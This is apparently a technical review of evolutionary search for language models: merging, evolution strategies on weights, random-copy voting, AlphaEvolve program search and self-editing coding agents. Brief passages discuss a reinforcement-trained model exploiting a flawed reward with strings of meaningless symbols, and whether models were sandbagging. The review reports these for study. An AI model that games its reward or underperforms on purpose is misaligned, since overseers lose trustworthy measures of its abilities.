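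*Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that merging stays inside this region if the multipliers are not negative and add up to 1. Many merges don't meet that condition. Sakana's multipliers added up to nearly 2, which put the child outside the triangle between its parents. *Hyper-ES* (2026), which merges directions found by evolution strategies, tried common scales from 1.0 to 3.0 and found the best results between 2.6 and 2.9. But amplifying the parents' changes still uses only directions from their training.

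Wang, Guo and colleagues propose MERGEvolve, which adds other directions to the search. It merges ten specialists, giving more weight to those that do well on the target task, and then improves the result with ten rounds of evolution strategies, testing ten noisy copies in each round.

On the DROP reading test, MERGEvolve scored 37.0%, compared with 30.4% for the best parent and 22.6% for an average weighted by performance. Starting the noise search from the best parent instead of the merge gave 29.8%, so starting from the merge helped. On a set of science questions, the final model scored 69.7% and the weighted average 69.0%, which leaves little gain to attribute to the noise search. The researchers did not report the merged starting model's own score, which would have shown directly how much each stage contributed.

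Wang, Guo and colleagues also looked for new capabilities by collecting the questions that all ten parents had failed. The evolved model solved 13.95% of these on the science test, 9.46% on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, and 7.81% on a harder version of MMLU. They conclude that the method generates capabilities the parents lacked. But all three scores are below what random guessing would get on these multiple-choice tests, which is about 25% on the first two, which usually offer four options, and about 10% on the third, which offers up to ten.

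On MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers are much harder to guess, the model solved 2.26% of the problems that every parent had failed. The paper reports no control in which the parents try those problems again, so the parents may already have had latent abilities that a small change to the weights happened to bring out.

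## Search by small random changes to a trained model's weights

MERGEvolve ended with ten rounds of evolution strategies. Other researchers skip the merge and apply this method directly to one trained language model. Checking whether an ability is new should then be easier, because there is only one parent model to test. Researchers still disagree about whether these searches create abilities or bring out ones the model already had.

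### Moving towards the noise that helped

Each step of evolution strategies makes N copies of the current weights and adds different random noise to each copy. The program scores the copies, then converts each score into a standardised score, z, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

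new weights = old weights + α × (z1 × noise 1 + z2 × noise 2 + … + zN × noise N) / N

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the move. Suppose a model has two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and the program tests four copies on ten problems. The program multiplies the noise by 0.1 before adding it to the weights.

| Copy | Noise | Weights tested | Problems solved | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
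| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.60, −0.15) | 6 | +1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (0.45, −0.10) | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.55, −0.35) | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | (−1.0, 0.0) | (0.40, −0.20) | 4 | −1 |

Adding the noise of the first two copies and subtracting that of the last two gives (1.0, 3.0), and dividing by four gives (0.25, 0.75). With α = 0.04, the new weights are 0.51 and −0.17. The algorithm discards all four copies, and the next step adds fresh noise to the new weights.

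This procedure improves the average score of many copies of the model, each with small random changes to the current weights. It therefore favors weights that score 80% and stay there after a small change over weights that score 90% but drop to 20%. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, randomly samples several answers from a single model and adjusts its weights to make the better answers more likely.

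### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to change every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, with 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Researchers had long assumed that the method could not work on large models, because a few random directions would give little information about a space with billions of dimensions.

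Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 49, 41 and 73 and a target of 17, one answer is 49 − (73 − 41). The search used 200 training puzzles and scored 15,000 variants over 500 steps. The reinforcement-learning runs used several implementations and evaluated the same number of answers as the search. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 new puzzles.

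| Starting model | Before training | Best reinforcement-learning run | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning in every row of the table, but the size of the lead depends on how well reinforcement learning is implemented. In the 2025 version of the paper, the best reinforcement-learning result for the 3B model was 32.5%. The 2026 revision added stronger implementations, one of which reached 43.8%, cutting the lead from 28 points to about 17. On standard mathematics tests, Qiu and colleagues claim only that evolution strategies are competitive. They also chose which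 trained models to present partly by their scores on those same tests, which tends to inflate the results.

The gains on Countdown are large, but the starting scores come from one attempt per puzzle, so they do not show that the ability was new. Allowing more attempts would not settle this either, because guessing works well on short puzzles. In the example above, three numbers and four operations allow 192 equations, eight of which reach 17. A program that wrote valid equations at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of solving this puzzle on each attempt, and an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Cover@τ gives a more useful comparison because it measures how often each model succeeds per attempt.

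Scores rose more on two other puzzles. On ARC-AGI, where the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, a 14B model's score rose from 0.2% to 29.5%. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, a 3B model's score rose from 2.5% to 69.5%, although the paper's appendix gives the final score as 66.5%. The ARC-AGI prompt requires a Python function with a particular name inside a particular kind of code block, and the paper does not report how many of the starting model's failures came from not following these instructions.

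In the Sudoku example printed in the paper, the starting model copied the sample answer from its prompt. The test is also easier than it looks, because only 288 completed 4-by-4 grids exist. If each of the 800 training puzzles had a solution picked at random from these grids with equal probability, about 94% of the grids would have appeared as solutions during training. The search used only scores, so memorising the grids would have been hard, but the test does not rule it out.

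### How far the weights moved

Qiu and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting points and found that, in most of the Countdown runs, the changes to the weights looked almost like a random walk. With their settings, 500 steps in unrelated directions would move a typical weight by about 0.002, only twice the size of the noise they added to make a single copy.

The search also tried few directions, since its 15,000 noise patterns cover at most 15,000 of about three billion dimensions, or five in a million. If only a handful of directions improved the model, the search should have missed them. Either many directions help, or the directions that matter are so broad that most random noise points partly along them. In either case, a program might do well by guessing once instead of improving the model in steps.

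### Guessing, selecting and voting

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested exactly this. They define *solution density* as the probability that random noise raises a model's score by at least some margin:

δ(m) = P[score(weights + noise) ≥ score(weights) + m]

If a model scores 60%, and 40 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, its solution density for a margin of five points is 0.04. Gan and Isola found that density rises with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, none of the noisy copies of the 0.5B model matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 64% of the copies of the 32B model did. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

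If noise moved scores up or down at random, half the copies would match or beat the original, so 64% is only modestly better than chance. The larger change as models grow is that the noise stops breaking them. Gan and Isola used the same amount of noise at every size, which may have been too much for the small models. With less noise and a vote among the best copies, the 0.5B model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.9% to 54.1%.

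The copies are also specialists. Noise that helps most with mathematics often hurts chemistry or story ordering, and the scores on different tasks become less correlated as models grow. Gan and Isola call such a neighbourhood a thicket, and built a method called RandOpt to use it:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the starting model.
2. Score each copy on 200 training problems and keep the best 50.
3. On a new problem, let the 50 copies vote and return the most common answer.

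The first two steps amount to a random-search baseline. Gan and Isola also ran evolution strategies with about the same number of variants (30 copies for 167 steps). The table shows their results for the 3B Qwen model.

| Method | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| Starting model with voting | 12.8% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | 32.6% | 83.2% |
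| Evolution strategies | 55.6% | 85.8% |
| RandOpt | 58.4% | 87.1% |
| Evolution strategies with voting | 61.9% | 87.9% |

RandOpt gives 50 answers to every question, so the fair comparison is with the last row, evolution strategies with voting. On GSM8K, that method beat RandOpt for all six models tested, mostly by about a percentage point. On Countdown, RandOpt did better for four of the six, including a 7B model where it led by 85.0% to 75.6%. Inheritance, which makes evolution strategies a search rather than a set of independent random draws, added little on GSM8K and nothing consistent on Countdown.

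RandOpt relies heavily on voting, and its best single copy does much worse than the group. But a single model can be trained to get most of the improvement. Gan and Isola trained a 1.5B model on answers written by the 50 copies, and its GSM8K score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the group's 76.4%.

The results depend on what the model learned earlier. RandOpt failed on a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, and it scored near zero on networks with random weights at every size. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern with a tiny network that continues curves. When they trained it on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, its noisy copies continued a line in many different ways, some of them good. Adding noise to an untrained network produced nothing useful. A network trained only on lines was already so good at them that noise could not improve it. The noise seems to determine which of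 its learned kinds of curve the network produces.

### Fixed formats and solved problems

A model's benchmark score can rise because it reasons better or because it puts its answers in the format the grading program requires. Gan and Isola measured these effects separately on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. With RandOpt, the 3B model scored 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems that the starting model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points (about 162 problems) came from those it had answered incorrectly. The gain is larger than in the table above because the starting model scores only about 56% under this stricter grading.

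Gan and Isola compared one answer from the starting model with a vote by 50 copies. This does not establish that the 162 are problems the starting model "could not solve before", as they describe them. Some will be problems that it would often get right on a second or third try.

A footnote to their main table describes one row as pass@50 for the starting model, which would be the missing control, but the footnote is almost certainly wrong. For the 1.5B model on Countdown, the row gives 19.5%, while majority voting gives 30.8%. Pass@50 should be at least as high as the voting score, because a vote cannot return a right answer that none of the voters gave. On two of the tasks, the 0.5B model even scores lower in this row than it does with a single answer. The row's figure of 28.5% for the 3B model on Countdown is therefore not good evidence that evolution strategies solved nearly twice as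 many puzzles in one attempt as the starting model could solve in 50.

Gan and Isola considered whether the models had been *sandbagging*, or performing below their ability because of how someone trained them. They think not, because guessing also improved OLMo 3, a model whose training data and methods are public. This rules out a deliberate handicap, but a model can have abilities it rarely uses even if nobody hid them.

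Gan and Isola say their results fit the view that later training selects or sharpens latent skills. They leave open how far guessing can take a model beyond what it could already do. The gains flatten as the number of copies grows, and Gan and Isola suggest that going further may require leaving the neighbourhood of the starting weights. Good solutions may be rare there, and a search would again need many structured steps to find them.

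### Problems gained and problems lost

*Neural Thickets* mostly counts correct answers from a single attempt or a single vote. Hayes and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at each problem, which comes closer to testing what the search added. They share a laboratory with most of the team behind *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, and the two groups overlap.

They first trained six Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on GSM8K using both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. Reinforcement learning typically scored higher when each model had one attempt. The two methods usually scored about the same with two attempts, and beyond that evolution strategies scored higher, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts. Given enough attempts, the original Qwen-2.5 models outscored the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but they didn't outscore the versions trained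 with evolution strategies at any number of attempts tested.

The pattern continued with larger models and harder problems. Here Hayes and colleagues compared their models with published reinforcement-trained models from other teams. Evolution strategies led at every k above 1 for a 7B model on MATH500 and a 14B model on OlympiadBench, two sets of competition problems. For a 32B model on Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the lead grew with k. Those published models came from different training programmes, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on GSM8K.

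For the 7B model, Hayes and colleagues also counted how many problems each method solved that the starting model didn't, and how many it failed that the starting model had solved. They appear to have counted a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers was right.

| Test | Evolution strategies: gained | Evolution strategies: lost | Reinforcement learning: gained | Reinforcement learning: lost |
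|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 84 | 24 | 52 | 106 |

Evolution strategies solved 60 more problems than the starting model, while reinforcement learning solved 54 fewer, a gap of 114. Evolution strategies lost fewer of the problems the starting model could solve, which accounts for 82 of the 114, and gained more new ones, which accounts for the other 32. Most of its advantage over reinforcement learning therefore came from preserving variety the starting model already had.

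The 84 gains are harder to interpret because some could be luck. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts and the search changes nothing. The model will fail 128 attempts in a row 53% of the time, so about a quarter of such problems would look like gains and another quarter would look like losses. Since luck produces gains and losses in equal numbers, it can't alone explain 84 gains against 24 losses, and the search did raise the success rate on some problems.

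The search may have raised success rates that were already above zero. A problem whose rate went from 0.1% to 2% would count as a gain about four times in five. Whether this is a new capability depends on the threshold, as with the tank problem at the start of this report. To find out whether the starting model could already solve those 84 problems occasionally, someone would have to give it several thousand attempts at them.

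More varied answers can also help a model guess. On more than a quarter of the problems that reinforcement learning lost, the model it trained gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The model trained by evolution strategies varied its wrong answers more, which makes it more likely to hit the right number by accident.

Guessing cannot explain everything, though. Hayes and colleagues also scored the models on the most common of their k answers, instead of on whether any answer was correct. An accidental right answer would seldom win such a vote, yet evolution strategies still overtook reinforcement learning as k grew. On two of the three tests, the reinforcement-trained model did worse under voting than the starting model.

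### Abilities that nobody rewarded

Preserving variety means keeping abilities that the fitness function does not reward. Qiu and colleagues found an example when they trained a 7B model to be concise. Their fitness function compared the length of the model's answer with that of the shortest correct one and ignored whether the answer was right. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies gave equally short answers without producing such strings, even with no penalty.

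Qiu and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies are inherently less likely to exploit a flawed fitness function. They suggest that a loophole usually works only for very particular weights, so copies with noise added to those weights score badly. That is plausible when the exploit is a string of symbols, but their evidence is one task with two training prompts. Noisy copies would still score well if the loophole were as wide as the one in Feldt's landing simulator, which any large enough force could exploit.

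### One push for every question

If a small change to the weights can improve a model so much, the change may be acting as a switch that turns on an ability the model already has. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for such a switch in models adapted by ordinary gradient training. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, and asked how much of its effect is the same for every question.

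As a model reads a question, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Fine-tuning changes these numbers. Suppose it adds (1.0, 0.2) to the hidden state for one question and (1.0, −0.2) for another. The shared part is the average, (1.0, 0), and only the 0.2s depend on the question. Measured by the sum of squares, the shared part is 1/1.04 of the change, or 96%. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that the shared part averaged 83% of the change.

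They then kept only the shared part, and 85% of the improvement remained. Next they trained a *shift adapter*, which learns one list of numbers per layer and adds the same list to the hidden state for every question. Its average accuracy across the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the starting models. On a 1.5B model, the adapter learns about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA learns 9.2 million.

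A constant push is the same for every question, so any difference between the answers has to come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already had the ability in "potentiality". They explain neural thickets the same way, suggesting that random noise sometimes pushes the model into a state where it uses an ability it already has.

Most of the improvement can also occur without the shared part. Removing it and keeping the rest preserved 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it preserved 75% and 84%. Since the shared part and the rest can each produce most of the gain, their effects overlap heavily.

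### Rules that pretraining cannot supply

Gröger and colleagues also trained models on two arbitrary rules, a cipher that replaces the first letter of a word according to a made-up key and a table that pairs words at random. No model could have learned these from its earlier training. The shared part of the LoRA change kept 74% of the improvement on these rules, compared with 92% on rules the model could already follow, such as repeating the last word.

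The drop is in the direction we would expect if the ability were latent, but 74% is still high. A bigger problem is that a shift adapter trained on an arbitrary rule did as well as LoRA, so a constant shift can store information the model never had. Its success therefore doesn't prove that an ability was latent.

Gröger and colleagues address this by testing new inputs. If the push also works on questions outside the training set, they say it has brought out an existing capacity. If it works only on the training items, they say the model has memorised them. They describe the arbitrary rules as a mixture in which training adds the table and the original model supplies the ability to use one. This distinction is reasonable, but a model could also learn a general method during training and apply it to new inputs, so the test separates memorising from generalising better than it separates old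 abilities from new ones.

Picking the best of many random copies can add only a little information about a task. The noise in each copy has nothing to do with the task, so the task influences the result only through the choice of copy. Choosing one of 5,000 copies conveys at most log2(5,000), or 12.3 bits. An arbitrary rule can require far more. A key that scrambles all 26 letters contains 88 bits, so the best copy could not contain the whole key except by an extremely unlikely coincidence. If a copy chosen this way has a complicated skill, nearly all of that skill must have come from the starting weights. This limit applies only to choosing a single copy, since keeping 50 copies and combining their answers by vote can convey more.

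Evolution strategies have a much higher limit on how much information the scores can add to the weights. A run that scores 15,000 variants on 200 problems each could add up to about 115,000 bits. In practice most of that is noise, but the method could still add something that the weights did not already contain.

### Starting from random weights

Evolution strategies can train networks from random weights. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used them to train networks to play video games and control simulated robots, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning. The same year, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley used them to train an image classifier with about three million weights. According to Qiu and colleagues, it performed nearly as well as one trained by gradient descent when the population was large enough.

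*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) applies this search to language models. Large populations normally take a lot of computing resources because every copy needs its own noise for every weight, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs a million random numbers per copy. The researchers instead generated two lists of 1,000 random numbers for each copy and filled the grid by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. This makes the noise in each copy much less varied, but averaging over many copies can still move the weights in almost any direction.

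Researchers used small random weight changes to train a small recurrent language model, starting from random weights. The model used only whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary gradient training handles poorly. A network with random weights cannot predict text, so the ability was entirely new. However, the search selected for it directly, because the fitness function measured prediction.

Gan and Isola showed that random guessing from the same kind of start achieves nothing, so the search succeeds here because each step keeps a little of what earlier steps found. Architecture search shows a similar contrast. Random sampling nearly matched evolution among good networks but fell far behind it in AutoML-Zero's search space, where most programs are useless.

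### Latent or new

The two readings are easier to reconcile than their defenders suggest, because they fit different starting points. Near a large trained model, a single round of guessing does about as well as hundreds of steps, most of the measured GSM8K gain under strict marking comes from formatting, and improvements flatten as the search grows. These results favour the latent reading. Starting from random weights, however, evolution strategies succeed where guessing fails, so they can create abilities.

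Some of the disagreement is also about where to look for a latent ability. The usual test samples more answers from one set of weights, while random guessing samples more sets of weights. If one noisy copy in 100 reliably solves a problem that the original never solves, the ability is common near the original model but absent from its answers. Gan and Isola's view of a trained model as a whole neighbourhood of weights would count that ability as latent. Under this report's definition, it would be new if the original also failed under many different prompts, even though random guessing was enough to find it. For predicting what a small modification could bring out of a model, the nearby weights matter as well as the model's answers.

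A decisive experiment has to begin with a model that certainly lacks the ability. Researchers could start with the curve-drawing network, which takes little compute. They could train it on every shape except sawtooth waves, and then reward copies for continuing a sawtooth. They would give guessing and evolution strategies the same number of evaluations and test both on new sawtooth waves. If search only reveals abilities the model already has, evolution strategies should stop improving at about the level of the best guess and produce some blend of familiar shapes. If search can create new abilities, the curve should keep getting closer to a sawtooth long after guessing has stopped improving.

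The fitness function would need to give partial credit. If every copy scores zero, the standardised scores give no indication of how to change the weights. The Avida populations that earned energy only for EQU had a similar problem. Scoring each copy by the distance between its drawn curve and the true one would avoid this.

Researchers could take a language model with public training data, such as OLMo 3, and test it on a skill that does not appear in that data. The skill could be an invented arithmetic operation, with its definition withheld and new numbers in the test. The starting model should get thousands of attempts, under several prompts, and the comparison should count how often each model succeeds. As a further control, researchers could put the operation's definition in the starting model's prompt. If the starting model then did as well as the evolved one, the search would have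 supplied a missing rule to a model that could already calculate. If the evolved model still did much better on new numbers, it would have gained some skill in carrying out the calculation, which would be hard to explain as an ability already latent in the starting model.

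## Search over programs and agents written by language models

A model often still works after noise is added to its weights, but a random edit usually breaks a program. Architecture searches such as Genesys therefore let a language model propose the edits. Other researchers have applied the same method to open problems in mathematics and to the code of AI agents.

### Mutations that draw on knowledge

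Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, a description of the problem and an *evaluator*, which is a program that scores each candidate. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parent program from an archive, along with a few others that scored well.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores, and ask a language model to improve the parent.
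3. Apply the model's edit and run the new program through the evaluator.
4. Add the new program and its score to the archive.

The evaluator is the fitness function. The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island searches, in which several groups of programs evolve separately. Each prompt contains several programs, so the model can also recombine them, but nobody controls which parts it takes.

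AutoML-Zero had to find every useful instruction through random mutation, whereas a language model can propose many useful changes from the start. For example, one of AlphaEvolve's edits replaced the training method Adam with AdamW, a well-known refinement. Random changes to the text would almost never produce that edit, but it appears many times in the machine-learning code used to train language models.

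This knowledge does not always help. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) evolved rules for trading futures, with 1,000 evaluations per search. It scored each rule by its Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with how much they vary. In some searches, hand-coded operations edited the program directly. In others, a language model with eight billion weights rewrote an English description of the rule, and the program was derived from that.

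On later market data, the winning rules from the hand-coded searches averaged 0.35, and those from searches with the untrained language model averaged −0.22. After the researchers trained the model on examples of edits that improved a rule, the average rose to 0.45. The difference between 0.45 and 0.35 could be chance, but the trained model clearly improved scores faster during the search. The comparison measured search effort by the number of evaluations, although a language model call takes far more compute than a hand-coded edit.

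As with Genesys, the language model may already contain the idea behind an improvement, so the random-search baseline is repeated independent sampling from the same model.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 products

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The usual method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products.

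A smaller case shows how to use fewer multiplications. Multiplying the complex numbers 2 + 3i and 4 + 5i normally takes four, but three are enough: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. The real part of the answer is 8 − 15 = −7, and the imaginary part is 45 − 8 − 15 = 22. The trick is to add entries before multiplying and then combine the products.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

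The reduction in multiplications grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices of complex numbers, five levels of the new method reduce the count from 49^5 (about 282 million) with Strassen's version to 48^5 (about 255 million). Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues note that they cannot be applied to blocks in this way. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

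To specify a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products, one must state how much each of the 16 entries in each matrix contributes to each product, and how much each product contributes to each of the 16 entries in the answer. That makes 48 numbers for each of the 48 products, or 2,304 in total, and they must satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for these numbers by gradient descent, and evolved that program rather than writing the numbers itself.

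The fitness function rewarded programs that found methods with few products and did so from many random starting points. One improved program took 15 mutations, which added noise, changed the optimiser and pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The researchers had written a request for near-whole numbers into the prompt, so at least that part of the approach came partly from them.

The search targeted the 48-product method, but nobody had designed it. The evaluator checks the method by rounding the numbers to whole or half values and testing whether the equations hold exactly, a calculation anyone can easily repeat.

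Novikov and colleagues also tested the system without evolution, giving the language model the same starting program every time. They ran this test on matrix multiplication and on *kissing numbers*, which count how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The full system ended with better results on both. This is good evidence that inheritance helped, but the published curves average over many matrix sizes or dimensions, so they do not show whether repeated sampling from the starting program would have found the 48-product method.

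### Results since 2025 and who checked them

AlphaEvolve's first report covered more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For instance, it raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) continued this work with mathematicians including Terence Tao.

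Such results are only as reliable as the checks on them. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it. The paper describes using AlphaEvolve to find structures that help prove limits on what fast algorithms can achieve. In AlphaEvolve's engineering work, chip designers validated a circuit change, and experts confirmed that optimised code was correct for every possible input.

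Results from 2026 suggest that people still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions, and they repeatedly redesigned the search, though they did not design the solutions themselves.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* revisits a problem from Fourier analysis in which AlphaEvolve had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). The researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method they tried, including plain sampling, then found a bound of 0.3482. Changing the problem by hand improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

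### Equal budgets for evolution and sampling

The same researchers compared evolution with simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, with few expert hints.

*Independent sampling* repeatedly used the model to generate complete programs and kept the best one. *Sequential sampling* generated a batch of programs, then gave the model a random selection of those that had run and used it to generate another batch. This let ideas accumulate but did not choose parents by score, so it is close to the control without selection described at the start of this report.

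| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve, as published | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle formed by a set of points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
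| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

On the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. So inheritance seems to have helped, while choosing parents by score gave no clear advantage. The evidence is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

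Hints in the prompt made a large difference to ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing. Its usual prompt tells the model, among other things, to vary the sizes of the circles and to consider a particular software library. The system reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer one. A study that gives such hints only to its own system will make its search look more efficient than it is.

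The developers' main reply to this kind of criticism is their own test, in which AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution. Both findings can be true, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Its lead is clearest on the kissing number, where none of the $20 methods came close. A good arrangement of spheres is hard to write down in one attempt, but a search can improve it gradually. Sebastian Risi, one of the three researchers behind the simple baselines, also works at Sakana AI, so the comparison did not come entirely from outside critics.

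Developers of newer systems have also begun to match budgets. With matched budgets, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems. *TurboEvolve* (2026) matches the number of tokens when it compares one request for several programs with several requests for one program each. These experiments can show which evolutionary system is better, but not whether evolution was necessary.

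### Which edits raised the scores

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the edits made during searches as well as the final scores. They recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, across four systems and 16 problems, and used a language model to classify every edit.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer, but they had about 1.5 times the odds of improving the score. In a typical search, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, so part of the search budget went to restoring deleted code.

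The winning programs were also only a few edits away from the starting ones, typically six in the mathematics runs and four in the programming contests, so most of the 100 steps were not part of the path to the winning program.

To see how much late improvement came from tuning, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method and 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program evolution found by the end of the run. On one geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886. The tuned programs also came from evolution, so the result casts doubt on the value of the later search but not on the structures found early on.

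The researchers also returned to 36 points where a run had set a new record and gave a model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the record score. Pelleriti and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvements are broadly reproducible. That reading is generous, because if a record beat its parent by 2%, a program that scores 76% of the record is much worse than the parent.

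### Agents that edit their own code

The programs described so far solve problems separate from the search itself. An AI agent is also partly a program, because it combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the code that gives the model instructions and tools and decides what happens after each answer. An agent that can write software can therefore edit its own scaffold.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a population-based search on this idea. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system tests each change on programming tasks instead.

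The search started with one agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. At each step, the system picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few children. The parent read records of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The resulting child joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

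After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. The starting agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always editing the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
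| Archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always editing the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline because it kept its latest working agent even when an edit had made it worse, which a simple hill climber would not do. The version in the last row always builds on the best agent so far, so it is a fairer test of whether the population helps. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot, where 8 points is only four of the 50 tasks.

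Other evidence also suggests that worse agents can be useful parents. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored below their own parents, much as some Avida programs needed a harmful mutation before they could perform EQU.

Selection also inflated the scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2% on the whole benchmark, so the gain there was 16.5 points rather than the 24 measured on the search tasks.

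### The tools the agents added

The researchers wanted better tools but did not design them or tell the agents which features to add. The best agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing a specific piece of text without rewriting everything around it. They also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and use a language model to choose the best result. Human designers had already built similar features into other coding agents.

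The starting agent had only one attempt at each task, so part of the improvement may come from the later agent's extra attempts rather than greater skill. A fairer control would give the starting agent the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing between them.

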